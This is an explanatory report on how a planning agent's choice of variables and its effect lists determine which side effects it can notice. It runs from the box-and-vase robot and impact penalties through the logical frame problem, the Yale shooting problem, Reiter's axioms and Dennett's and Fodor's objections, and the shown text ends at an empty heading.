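# How an agent's learned variables decide which side effects it can see

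## Background: how an agent's variables decide which changes it can notice

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a robot that tidies an office or a program that schedules deliveries. An agent that plans compares possible actions before it takes any of them. To do so, it needs a model that describes the conditions the world can be in and how each action turns one condition into another. Every model leaves things out, and the designer who builds it, or the algorithm that learns it from data, determines which aspects of the world it includes and which of those each action can alter. An action may therefore have consequences that the model omits, and an agent that compares actions by their modelled consequences has no reason to avoid them.

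### States, variables and models

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and a *variable* is one aspect of it that can take different values over time. (Logicians often call a variable a *fluent*, and machine learning researchers call it a *feature*.) In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe an office robot with six variables: where the robot is, how tidy the lab is, whether mail is waiting, whether the robot holds mail, whether someone has asked for coffee, and whether the robot holds coffee. Location and tidiness take five values each and the other four are yes/no, which makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Each further yes/no variable doubles the number of states. They note that choosing the variables is an important part of designing the problem.

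The standard mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward that scores how well the agent is doing. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. The name MDP comes from the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. In their office example, if the designer drops the variable for whether the robot holds coffee, the success of a delivery depends on whether the robot visited the coffee room earlier, and the present state no longer contains that information. In current usage, a *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and action, and is often a neural network trained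 on data.

A *factorization* describes the whole state as a list of separate variables, together with a statement of which influence which. An MDP in this form is a *factored MDP*. In the version that Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) give in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, the probability of a next state is a product with one term per variable:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i' \mid \text{whatever influences variable } i \text{ under action } a)$$

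For the office robot's action of moving one room counterclockwise, a full table of transitions between 400 states has 160,000 entries, while the factored version needs 66 numbers. The move affects only the robot's location, and the other five variables change independently of it.

Much of that economy comes from the *persistence assumption*: by default, a variable keeps its value unless the model says the action changes it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give it in its simplest form. A state s is the set of statements that are currently true. Each action a has a list of statements it makes true, Add(a), and a list it makes false, Del(a), and the next state is

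$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

Anything on neither list stays the same. Probabilistic models can use a looser default. In *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000), Koller and Parr give each variable a default pattern of change, which may include change unrelated to the agent, and then list for each action the variables whose pattern it alters. Some default like this is hard to avoid, because listing everything an action leaves unchanged would take too long, a difficulty logicians call the frame problem. But leaving a variable off an action's list assumes that the action doesn't alter the variable's default behavior, and that assumption can be false.

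### Two definitions of a side effect

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* defines a side effect as "any change to the state" that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), published the same year, changes the wording to "any change in the real world" because it no longer assumes that the planning model agrees with the world. The rest of this report uses the second definition. A side effect does not have to be harmful under this definition, so a chair that ends up somewhere else counts too.

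This small rewording changes what a computer can check. Under the state-based definition, a program can compare the first and last states of a plan, count the variables that differ when the goal didn't require them to, and search for the plan with the lowest count. Klassen and colleagues built planners that do this. Under the world-based definition, no program can complete the count from the model alone. A plan can score zero under the state-based definition and still cause damage.

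An agent's model *registers* a change if the change alters the value of at least one variable in the model. An *invisible side effect* is a side effect that the model does not register. The rest of this report covers whether and when a planning agent produces invisible side effects, and what anyone can do about them.

### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. A simplified version of that room is enough to distinguish the cases.

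Four yes/no variables describe the room, giving 16 possible states: *box delivered*, *vase intact*, *floor dry* and *lamp on*. At the start, *box delivered* is no and the other three are yes. The vase is empty and stands on the straight line between the robot and the delivery point. The robot can carry the box *straight*, which takes one minute and breaks the vase, or *round*, which takes three minutes and disturbs nothing. Its objective is to deliver the box as quickly as possible.

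Suppose first that the model is accurate. The straight route has *box delivered* on its Add list and *vase intact* on its Del list, so the model correctly predicts that the vase will break. The robot goes straight anyway, because that route takes one minute instead of three and the objective doesn't penalise breaking the vase. This is the ordinary case, in which the model registers a side effect but the objective doesn't penalise it. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly indifferent to the variables it omits. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, make the same distinction with a robot that can observe the scratch it made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

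The ordinary case has a direct remedy. A designer who thinks of the vase can add it to the goal. One who does not can add an *impact penalty*, a cost for changing the world relative to some *baseline*, here the state at the start. Let the robot minimise

$$\text{cost} = \text{minutes} + \beta k$$

where k is the number of variables, apart from *box delivered*, that the model predicts will differ from the baseline. With β = 5 the straight route costs 1 + 5 = 6 and the round route costs 3, so the robot goes round. Any β above 2 has the same result, and nobody had to mention vases.

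### Three ways to break the vase without registering it

With the penalty unchanged, any one of three defects in the model reduces k to zero for the straight route. The route's total then falls back to one minute, and raising β from 5 to five million makes no difference, because β multiplies zero. The three-way split and its labels are this report's own, but two of the cases match items on Klassen and colleagues' list of reasons why people set incomplete goals.

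**Missing variable.** The model has no variable for the vase. Its three remaining variables give eight states, none of which records whether the vase is broken. Klassen and colleagues observe that even a person who foresees the accident cannot directly write "keep the vase intact" into the goal, because the goal can refer only to variables in the model. Innes and Lascarides (2019) give a medical example in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, where an agent prescribes a drug that harms carriers of a newly discovered gene. They assume that an agent unaware of the gene cannot detect whether a patient has it, so its records of past patients don't show who carried it.

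An agent can succeed at its task without revealing that it lacks a variable. *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability in Control Theory* (2025) tests a learning agent in a four-cell grid, where it sees its position but not a second variable called the mode. When the mode had no effect on movement, the agent still learned the correct route. When one mode reversed every action, so that "right" moved the agent left, it learned a wrong policy. The vase is like the harmless mode in that its condition affects neither the robot's reward nor its best delivery route, so training on deliveries alone gives no sign that a variable for the vase is missing.

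In the **missing influence** case, the model includes *vase intact*, but the straight route's Del list does not. By the persistence assumption, the model predicts that the vase will stay unbroken. Adding the vase to the goal no longer helps, because the model predicts that both routes will satisfy the enlarged goal and the straight one is quicker. Klassen and colleagues make this point about models whose dynamics wrongly rule out a side effect.

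Unlike a missing variable, this defect can be detected from the robot's observations. If the robot points its camera at the vase after the trip, the reading contradicts the prediction, and a learning algorithm can use the contradiction to correct the list. This only works if the robot looks, and by then the vase is already broken.

**Merged states.** Suppose the robot sets *vase intact* to yes whenever its camera detects a vase-shaped object standing upright. On the straight route, the box clips the vase and cracks it so badly that it can no longer hold water, but the vase stays standing. Because the variable has the same value for a whole vase and a cracked one that is still upright, it is yes before and after the trip, as the model predicted, and comparing predictions with readings reveals no error.

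Strictly speaking, a missing variable also merges states that differ only in that variable. The separate label is useful because a missing variable has to be added, while an existing variable that is too coarse has to be made finer.

States can also merge before the action. Suppose the vase stands in the path on a fraction p of mornings and on a shelf otherwise, and the model represents both arrangements as a single state. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves that a policy that uses only the reduced state must choose the same action in both situations, so it does worse than a policy that can distinguish them when the right action differs. In the room, if breaking the vase carries a five-minute penalty, a robot that can tell the arrangements apart averages 1 + 2p minutes, while one that can't averages the smaller of 1 + 5p and 3 minutes. At p = 0.4, these averages are 1.8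 and 3 minutes.

The side effect is still visible to the agent after this loss. A model with the right average includes the breakage as a 40% chance, so the penalty still acts on it, though crudely. The breakage disappears from the model when the training data never included the bad situation. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. To an agent trained there, a road with an ambulance and a road without one are the same state, and more time in the simulator cannot teach it to tell them apart. On a real road, it therefore keeps driving where it should pull over.

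### What can help in each case

| Case | What the model lacks | Can a look at the vase afterwards reveal the error? | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered but unpenalised | Nothing | There is no error in the model | An impact penalty or a fuller goal |
| Missing variable | Any variable for the vase | No, the reading has nowhere to go | A new variable, or a warning from outside |
| Missing influence | The effect of the straight route on the vase | Yes | A corrected list of effects, or a warning from outside |
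| Merged states | A value that separates cracked from whole | No, not with the same camera test | A finer variable, or a warning from outside |

A penalty that the agent computes from its own model is reliable only in the ordinary case. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly conclude that several published penalties assume the state representation is good enough to measure the deviation, so they do not directly apply when the representation does not match the environment.

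A penalty can sometimes prevent a change the model has no variable for, if that change also affects a variable the model does have. If the vase is full of water and *vase intact* is again deleted from the model, the straight route leaves a puddle and changes *floor dry* to no. The penalty on that change makes the robot go around, which protects the vase as well as the floor. This depends on luck, because an unmodelled change won't necessarily affect a modelled variable.

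Information from outside the model can take several forms, including advice from an expert. In the scheme of Innes and Lascarides, a cooperative and infallible expert watches the agent, gives advice when its results are poor enough, and can introduce variables the agent did not know about. Cooperation and infallibility are strong assumptions, and the scheme also presumes that the expert's measure of good results includes the vase.

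A person can also tell the agent that an action was bad without explaining why. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let an agent learn a penalty for pairs of states and actions from human feedback, even where it cannot observe the damage. They tested this on a simulated robot that pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid, where pushing it over some surfaces, such as a rug, does damage. With 500 samples, the robot did considerably less damage when it learned from penalties for randomly chosen state–action pairs or from strict approval or disapproval of its actions. It learned less well when they removed the surface type from its state, because the only feature left to learn from was whether it was pushing the box, and a penalty based on that feature has to be the same for rug and bare floor.

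Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they train a classifier to flag states in which the agent should ask for help. They assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent does have, such as the size or colour of a vehicle. One report of an unacceptable action is enough to show that a state is a blind spot, but no number of reports of acceptable actions can rule this out, because the agent may represent different real situations as the same state.

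The remaining option is to change the room instead of the model, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shares sample routes, and a person estimates the damage they would do, then rolls up the rug or moves the furniture, provided the robot can still finish its task. In the room with the box, somebody puts the vase on a shelf. The robot needs no new variable for this, but the person has to know that the vase is at risk.

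## 1969–1991: Stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged

The persistence assumption addresses a difficulty that McCarthy and Hayes met in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) when they tried to prove that a plan for making a telephone call would work. They wanted a program that chooses actions by deducing from logical formulas (axioms) that the actions will achieve its goal. The plan was to look up a person's number in the telephone book and dial it. Their axioms stated that the caller has a book and a telephone, the book lists the other person, the other person is at home, the caller learns a number by looking it up, and dialling a person's number reaches them if they are at home. These axioms did not prove that the two people would end up talking, because they did not rule out the caller's telephone vanishing, or the other person going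 out, while the caller was reading the book. McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the lookup axiom to exclude both, and admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc".

### Effect axioms and frame axioms

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reduces the difficulty to two actions. Each has an *effect axiom*, which describes what the action changes:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
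- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A reasoner can deduce from the two axioms that A ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every world that fits the axioms. The axiom for Move specifies only position, so a world in which moving an object turns it green also fits them.

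The direct repair is to add *frame axioms*, which state what an action does not change:

- After Move(x, p), object x has whatever colour it had before.
- After Paint(x, c), object x is wherever it was before.

It now follows that the colour is still blue after the move. But every pair of an action and a variable needs a frame axiom unless the action changes that variable. Most actions change very little, so M actions and N variables need almost MN frame axioms. For example, 100 actions that each change five of 1,000 variables have 500 effects and need 99,500 frame axioms. The *frame problem*, in its original technical sense, is how to reach the same conclusions without writing out all these axioms.

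Frame axioms can also be false. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, and *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) points out that a caller can't assume the other person will stay at home while the caller consults the phone book. A missing frame axiom does less harm than a false one. Without the axiom that Move leaves colour unchanged, the reasoner cannot infer what colour A is after the move, but it doesn't infer a wrong colour.

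### STRIPS: leave the rest of the database alone

In the same paper, McCarthy and Hayes sketched a solution, which was to describe an action by the variables it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced a planner that works this way and uses the Add and Del lists described in the previous section. The planner keeps a database of facts. To predict the result of moving A to the garden, it deletes "A is in the house" and adds "A is in the garden". It changes nothing else, so "A is blue" remains. Drew McDermott later named this the "sleeping dog" strategy. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of ten light bulbs, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. A STRIPS-like description of flipping one switch mentions only one bulb, whereas a state-by-state description has to cover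 all 1,024 states.

If a list is too short, the same copying produces a missing influence, because the outdated fact stays in the database.

STRIPS copies unchanged facts from one state to the next in its update procedure, and no formula expresses this step. Vo and Foo (2011) write in *Reasoning about Action* that STRIPS often cannot express domains with general constraints, simultaneous actions or observations at different times. Many logicians therefore wanted to state the persistence assumption in the logic itself.

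### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

The rule "an action leaves a variable alone unless there is evidence to the contrary" has an open-ended set of exceptions. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. But someone who learns about the pot of paint has to give up the conclusion that A is still blue. In the 1980s researchers developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, and tried them on the frame problem.

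McCarthy's version marks exceptions with a predicate, Abnormal. Write s for a situation (the state of the world at some moment) and do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in s. For every variable f,

$$f(s) \wedge \neg \mathrm{Abnormal}(f, a, s) \rightarrow f(do(a, s))$$

so a variable that is true stays true unless it is abnormal for that action. The reasoner then assumes as little abnormality as the axioms permit. More precisely, it rejects a possible history of the world if another possible history has some of the same abnormalities and no additional ones.

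Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this goes wrong in a very small story, since known as the *Yale shooting problem*. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. The axioms make the gun loaded after Load, and make Fred dead after Shoot if the gun was loaded. They list no effect for Wait. Everybody expects Fred to die, but two histories pass the test:

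| | After Load | After Wait | After Shoot | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | *alive*, during Shoot |
| Unwanted history | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive | *loaded*, during Wait |

The unwanted history comes from applying the default to the end of the story first. If Fred stays alive through the shot, as living things do by default, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired, because a loaded gun would have killed him. It was loaded after Load, so it must have become unloaded during Wait, while nobody was touching it. This counts as one abnormality, just as Fred's death does in the expected history. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so the reasoner cannot reject either history. It can conclude only what is true in both, that either Fred died or the gun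 became unloaded during Wait. With every nonmonotonic logic they used, Hanks and McDermott found that the conclusions were "much weaker" than they had intended.

The list of effects was complete and correct, but the default still did not imply that Fred dies. If the goal had been to make a loud noise, a planner with these axioms could not have established that firing the gun kills Fred.

Several repairs followed. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which changes happen as late as possible, which rules out the unloading during Wait. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that this preference fails on other examples. If somebody waits three times and then finds the gun unloaded, it places the unloading in the third wait, though nothing in the story suggests it happened then.

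Schubert raised a different objection, which bears more closely on side effects. A robot drops an object without knowing whether it is fragile. Under the effect axiom, the object breaks if it is fragile, so the robot should conclude that it may or may not be broken. A reasoner that minimises change instead concludes that the object did not break, and therefore that it was not fragile. Because it assumes persistence by default, it comes to believe that dropping the object was safe without any evidence that the object was sturdy.

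### Reiter's successor state axioms

Frame axioms state what each action leaves unchanged. The solution that stayed within classical logic, developed by Andrew Haas and then Schubert, instead lists the actions that can change each variable. In Schubert's example, a robot that stops holding an object must have put it down or dropped it. A robot that has only walked across the room has done neither, so it still holds the object. This one axiom about holding replaces separate frame axioms for walking, painting, and so on.

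Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to generate such axioms from the effect axioms automatically. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set out the construction. For a variable F, collect all the conditions under which an action makes F true into one formula, γ⁺, and all the conditions under which an action makes F false into another, γ⁻. Then, for any action a that is possible in situation s,

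$$F(do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a, s) \vee \big(F(s) \wedge \neg \gamma_F^-(a, s)\big)$$

Under a *successor state axiom*, a statement F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Their example is whether an object is broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, exploding a bomb next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object mends it. With a single robot, the axiom is

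$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Broken}(x, do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow\; & \big(a = \mathrm{drop}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Fragile}(x,s)\big) \\
\vee\; & \exists b\,\big(a = \mathrm{explode}(b) \wedge \mathrm{NextTo}(b,x,s)\big) \\
\vee\; & \big(\mathrm{Broken}(x,s) \wedge a \neq \mathrm{repair}(x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the robot paints an unbroken vase. Painting is neither dropping nor exploding, and the vase was not broken before, so all three lines on the right are false and the vase stays unbroken. The axiom covers painting, walking and every other harmless action without naming them, because the variable a ranges over all actions.

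These axioms give the right results in the earlier examples. Under the axiom for colour, only painting changes an object's colour, so A is still blue in the garden. In the Yale story, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is Load or the gun was loaded before. Waiting therefore leaves it loaded, and Fred dies. Only N axioms are needed, one per variable, instead of almost MN. However, *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes that an axiom becomes very long if thousands of actions can affect its variable.

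### What an omission does

The construction depends on a *completeness assumption* that γ⁺ and γ⁻ contain every condition under which any action changes F. Suppose whoever writes the effect axioms forgets to include dropping, so the axiom for Broken lacks its first line. If the robot then drops an intact, fragile vase with no bomb nearby, the two remaining lines are false, and the reasoner can prove that the vase is not broken.

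Before Reiter's construction, the same omission left the theory incomplete but not false. Effect axioms about bombs and repairs imply nothing about a dropped vase, so a reasoner with only those axioms could not deduce whether the vase broke. Reiter's construction replaces "if" with "if and only if", and the added "only if" implies that any action not listed as a cause of breaking does not break the vase. If dropping is left off the list by mistake, the theory therefore implies that dropping a vase does not break it. Under the older method, somebody would have had to write that false claim as a frame axiom and might have noticed the mistake, whereas under Reiter's method it follows without anyone writing it.

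If the robot sees the pieces on the floor, the observation contradicts the axiom, but the reasoner cannot withdraw the axiom because monotonic logic has no step for doing so. Someone has to correct the effect list and generate the axiom again.

Reiter's method handles one kind of ignorance well. If the full axiom is in place and the robot doesn't know whether the vase is fragile, the reasoner can prove neither that the vase breaks nor that it survives, which is the result Schubert wanted. The method allows for uncertainty about the value of a condition that the axiom names, but not about a condition or an action that the axiom leaves out.

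How much this matters depends on how often such lists are complete. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, writes that Reiter's approach avoids huge numbers of axioms about what does not change but needs "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, because it assumes that all possible causes of a kind of effect are known. Vo and Foo call the assumption that a variable changes if and only if the reasoner knows of an action that may change it "domain omniscience". They also stress that the conditions on each effect are as hard to list as the effects. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing these conditions the *qualification problem*. He and Hayes had already met it in their telephone example, where the relevant page may be missing from the phone book or the line may be dead.

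The assumption is more reasonable than it sounds in a small, closed domain. Bacchus and colleagues mention GOLOG, a programming language that builds on Reiter's theory, and a mail delivery program written in it that runs on two kinds of robot. A working mail robot shows that someone can list the effects that matter for delivering mail. It is weaker evidence that someone can list the effects on everything else in the corridor, because mail can arrive on time even if that list is incomplete.

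A modeller who doubts the list of possible causes can also make a weaker claim, because Schubert treated that list as a separate fact about the domain, which need not match the effect axioms. For the robot in the previous section, which carries a box past a vase, the modeller can name carrying the box along the straight route as a possible cause of breakage without stating when it breaks anything. The reasoner then cannot prove that the vase survives the trip, and a cautious planner could treat that as a reason to go round. This still requires someone to suspect the straight route. Schubert confined the method mainly to predictable worlds. He thought its ultimate limitation was the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which variables, and he considered probabilistic methods promising. Later work on factored models took that direction.

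### Indirect effects

Every effect so far has belonged directly to an action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that does not. A robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. A planner that follows the sleeping dog strategy updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It may well leave the spoon's recorded location unchanged, because the goal did not involve a spoon, and so miss a side effect.

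The *ramification problem* is how to describe an action without listing everything it changes indirectly. If the spoon had to be listed among the effects of taking the cup, every action that moves a container would need an entry for everything the container might hold. It is much shorter to state a general law that whatever is in a container is where the container is. Basic STRIPS cannot express such a law. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe an extension that divides the variables into *basic* ones, which actions change directly, and *derived* ones, which the planner recomputes from the laws after each action.

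Their example is a light that is on only when two switches are both up or both down. Switch a is up and switch b is down, so the light is off. When someone toggles a, the planner first changes the basic variable for a to down, then applies the law to derive that the light is on. The description of toggling does not mention the light. In the cup example, "the spoon is in the cup" would be basic and the spoon's location would be derived.

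The law alone does not determine which variable should be derived. After the robot lifts the cup out of the cupboard, "the spoon is in the cup" and "the spoon is in the cupboard" cannot both remain true. Either the spoon moved with the cup, or it left the cup and stayed in the cupboard, and both outcomes obey the law. Minimising the number of changes does not determine which one occurs, much as it did not decide between Fred's death and the unloaded gun. The modeller has to choose, using the knowledge that a spoon in a cup normally moves with it.

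Bacchus and colleagues point out that laws of this kind also violate Reiter's completeness assumption, because they can imply effects that no effect axiom mentions. Suppose the axiom for the spoon's location lists only actions that move the spoon itself. The axiom then implies that the spoon is still in the cupboard, while the law implies that it is in the robot's hand, so the theory is inconsistent. Without the law, the theory would be consistent but wrong about where the spoon is. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter extended the method to some of these laws by compiling their consequences into the successor state axioms, so that moving a container also moves what it holds.

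Researchers still work on the problem for newer kinds of model. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) requires a solution to derive every indirect effect from general laws, without a list of these effects as input, and to detect contradictions instead of silently repairing them. It adds that the laws cannot determine whether a planner should resolve a contradiction by replacing an old fact or by refusing the action. A planner can also derive only the indirect effects that follow from the laws it has been given. A law about containers covers the spoon but not a vase that stands in the way of a wide box.

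### What counts as solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which is fair by the standard of the 1969 paper. Given a fixed set of variables and a complete, correct account of what each action changes, several methods now derive everything that stays the same. They do so without a frame axiom for each pair of action and variable, and without allowing the unintended outcome in which Fred survives the shooting. Some also handle indirect effects, if the modeller supplies the laws governing them.

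Both the variables and the description of what each action changes are inputs to these methods. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues state that the frame problem concerns how to encode actions, not which variables to use to model the system. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor asked more broadly how a reasoner could know which of its beliefs an action affects. Fodor argued that even the claim that "most things stay the same" depends on the choice of concepts.

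Reiter's method treats the two kinds of omission differently. If the language has a term for the vase but an effect on it is missing, the theory implies that the vase is intact. If the language has no term for the vase, the method generates no axiom about it, so the theory implies nothing about it.

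## 1984–1998: The objection that “unchanged” depends on the choice of concepts

While logicians repaired the persistence assumption, philosophers asked whether an agent could apply it outside a small, closed domain. The best-known version of this question is a story about three robots that Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* uses to introduce the frame problem to non-specialists.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 decides to pull the wagon out of the room, an action it calls PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t). It does so before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 "knew that the bomb was on the wagon", but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

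The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after the robot begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, telling its designers that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", each of which it must first find and put on a list.

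### Why none of the robots has a missing variable

Dennett traces R1's failure to the persistence assumption in STRIPS and gives a kitchen example of the same mistake. If the definition of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, the model predicts that the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. In both cases, the missed change is an indirect effect, like the movement of the spoon in the cup.

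R1 has a variable for the bomb's location, but it either lacks or doesn't use the law that things on a wagon move with the wagon. Its model is therefore missing the influence of the wagon's movement on the bomb's location. Seeing the bomb on the wagon in the corridor would contradict R1's prediction, and the designers could add the law without giving R1 any new variables.

R1D1 and R2D1 fail because they run out of time, not because they predict anything false. To isolate this failure, Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making a noise, 0.5 to the door opening inwards, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon as it moves. Only the last number matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is another form of the problem of induction (how to justify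 beliefs about the future from past evidence). An agent could have all the right beliefs and still fail to use the one it needs. Dennett's supposition covers only effects the robot could detect, so it takes the robot's variables for granted.

A robot with no variable for the bomb could not know or deduce that the bomb was on the wagon. The explosion's cause could not surprise it either, because, as Dennett notes, surprise requires having expected something else. His example is a snack-making robot that should be surprised to find a beer glass glued to the shelf.

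R2D1's labels raise a further difficulty for side effects because they mark what is relevant to the current project, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that relevance changes with the project. Taking a cup out of a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because the cup can now be filled, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The bomb is relevant to R2D1 because it threatens the battery, but a vase in the wagon's path would not be. A robot that quickly and correctly ignored everything irrelevant to its goal would therefore ignore most of its side effects.

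Late in the essay, Dennett questions the variables themselves. He writes that the usual division of the world into objects with properties at times and places "may embody a fundamentally inappropriate parsing of nature" for planning. He suggests that perhaps a planner should represent histories and processes instead of a series of snapshots, but calls this handwaving. In a 1987 contribution to the debate, Jerry Fodor based an argument on the same doubt.

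### Fridgeons and grue

The usual defence of the persistence assumption is that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor asked what counts as a thing that can change. He called a particle a *fridgeon* at a given moment if and only if his fridge is on at that moment. When he turns on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. If facts about fridgeons count, this one action changes an astronomical number of facts. The defence therefore works only with the right predicates, and it doesn't specify which those are.

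The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Something is *grue* if it is green before some future time t, or blue from t onwards. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green seems to support equally well the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds after t.

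White explains in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs* why it begs the question to dismiss grue because its definition mentions an arbitrary time. Let *bleen* mean blue before t and green from t onwards. A person whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before t and bleen from t onwards". This has the same form as our definition of grue, including the mention of an arbitrary time.

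The problem with grue also arises for persistence. Suppose somebody puts a green emerald in a drawer before t and opens it after t. The emerald is still green if the default applies to *green*, but if the default applies to *grue*, it is still grue and therefore now blue.

Fridgeons are less troublesome in one respect, because a reasoner that knows the definition makes the same predictions about the fridge and the particles as everyone else and only counts more changes. It could also drop the word, since one fact about the fridge determines every fact about fridgeons. But other equally strange descriptions have no redundant variables.

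### Five bits described in three ways

An example world contains a fridge and four particles in a box. The bit f is 1 if the fridge is on and 0 if it is off. The bits x₁ to x₄ give the position of each particle, 0 for the left half of the box and 1 for the right. These five bits have 32 possible states. The bit a ⊕ b (a XOR b) is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal.

The *fridge code* keeps f and replaces each particle bit with

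$$y_i = x_i \oplus f$$

The fridge code loses no information, because xᵢ = yᵢ ⊕ f recovers the original bits. Suppose the fridge is off and the particles are at 1011, so the y bits are also 1011. Then someone turns on the fridge and the particles stay where they are. Only f changes in the plain description, but in the fridge code the y bits also go from 1011 to 0100, so five variables change.

The *particle code* works in the other direction. It keeps f and x₁ and replaces the other three bits with

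$$z_i = x_i \oplus x_1 \quad (i = 2, 3, 4)$$

Each z bit records whether a particle is on the opposite side from particle 1. For particles at 1011, x₁ is 1 and the z bits are 100. If all four particles switch sides, they end up at 0100, so x₁ becomes 0 and the z bits are still 100. The switch changes all four bits in the plain description, but only x₁ in the description that uses x₁ and the z bits.

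| Event | Plain bits | Fridge code | Particle code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fridge switches on | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Particle 1 switches sides | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All four particles switch sides | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The fridge switches on and all four particles switch sides | 5 | 1 | 2 |

All three descriptions carry the same information about the same events, but they disagree on which event is the largest. The number of changed variables therefore depends on the description as well as on the world. A count of zero over all five variables, however, means in every code that nothing happened, because each code gives different states different descriptions.

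An impact penalty like the one for the box-carrying robot uses this count. Suppose a robot's goal is to have the fridge on, and it gets a penalty of β for every other variable that changes. It can press the switch, or press the switch and move each of the four particles to the other side, and both options take equally long. With plain bits the penalties are 0 and 4β, so the robot just presses the switch. In the fridge code they are 4β and 0, so it also moves the particles. The robot's model is accurate and distinguishes the two outcomes. The penalty goes wrong because it exempts f as part of the goal, and in the fridge code f holds part of the information about each particle's position.

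### The same default makes different predictions

The choice of variables matters even more when the effect lists are incomplete. If a designer lists only one effect for the switch, that f becomes 1, the persistence assumption keeps every other variable unchanged. This is correct with plain bits. In the fridge code, however, it means that the y bits stay at 1011 while f becomes 1. These values decode to particle positions of 0100, so under this model, turning on the fridge sends every particle to the other side of the box.

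White reports a general result of this kind for circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as little abnormality as possible. In propositional logic, a suitable choice of basic variables can produce any outcome consistent with the axioms and the stated effects of the actions. Take the light from the previous section, which is off because its two switches don't match, with a up and b down. Someone moves a down. If the basic variables are the two switches, b stays down and the light comes on. If they are switch a and the light, the light stays off, and the reasoner concludes that b has moved up.

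White then considers a later system by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, which treats persistence as its own explanation. If a variable has the same value at two successive times, the second value needs no further explanation. This system can give either answer to the grue puzzle, depending on which variables are chosen as basic. White concludes that logic alone cannot identify the variables for which persistence is a sound default, and that these variables must reflect the causal structure of the world.

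### What AI researchers replied

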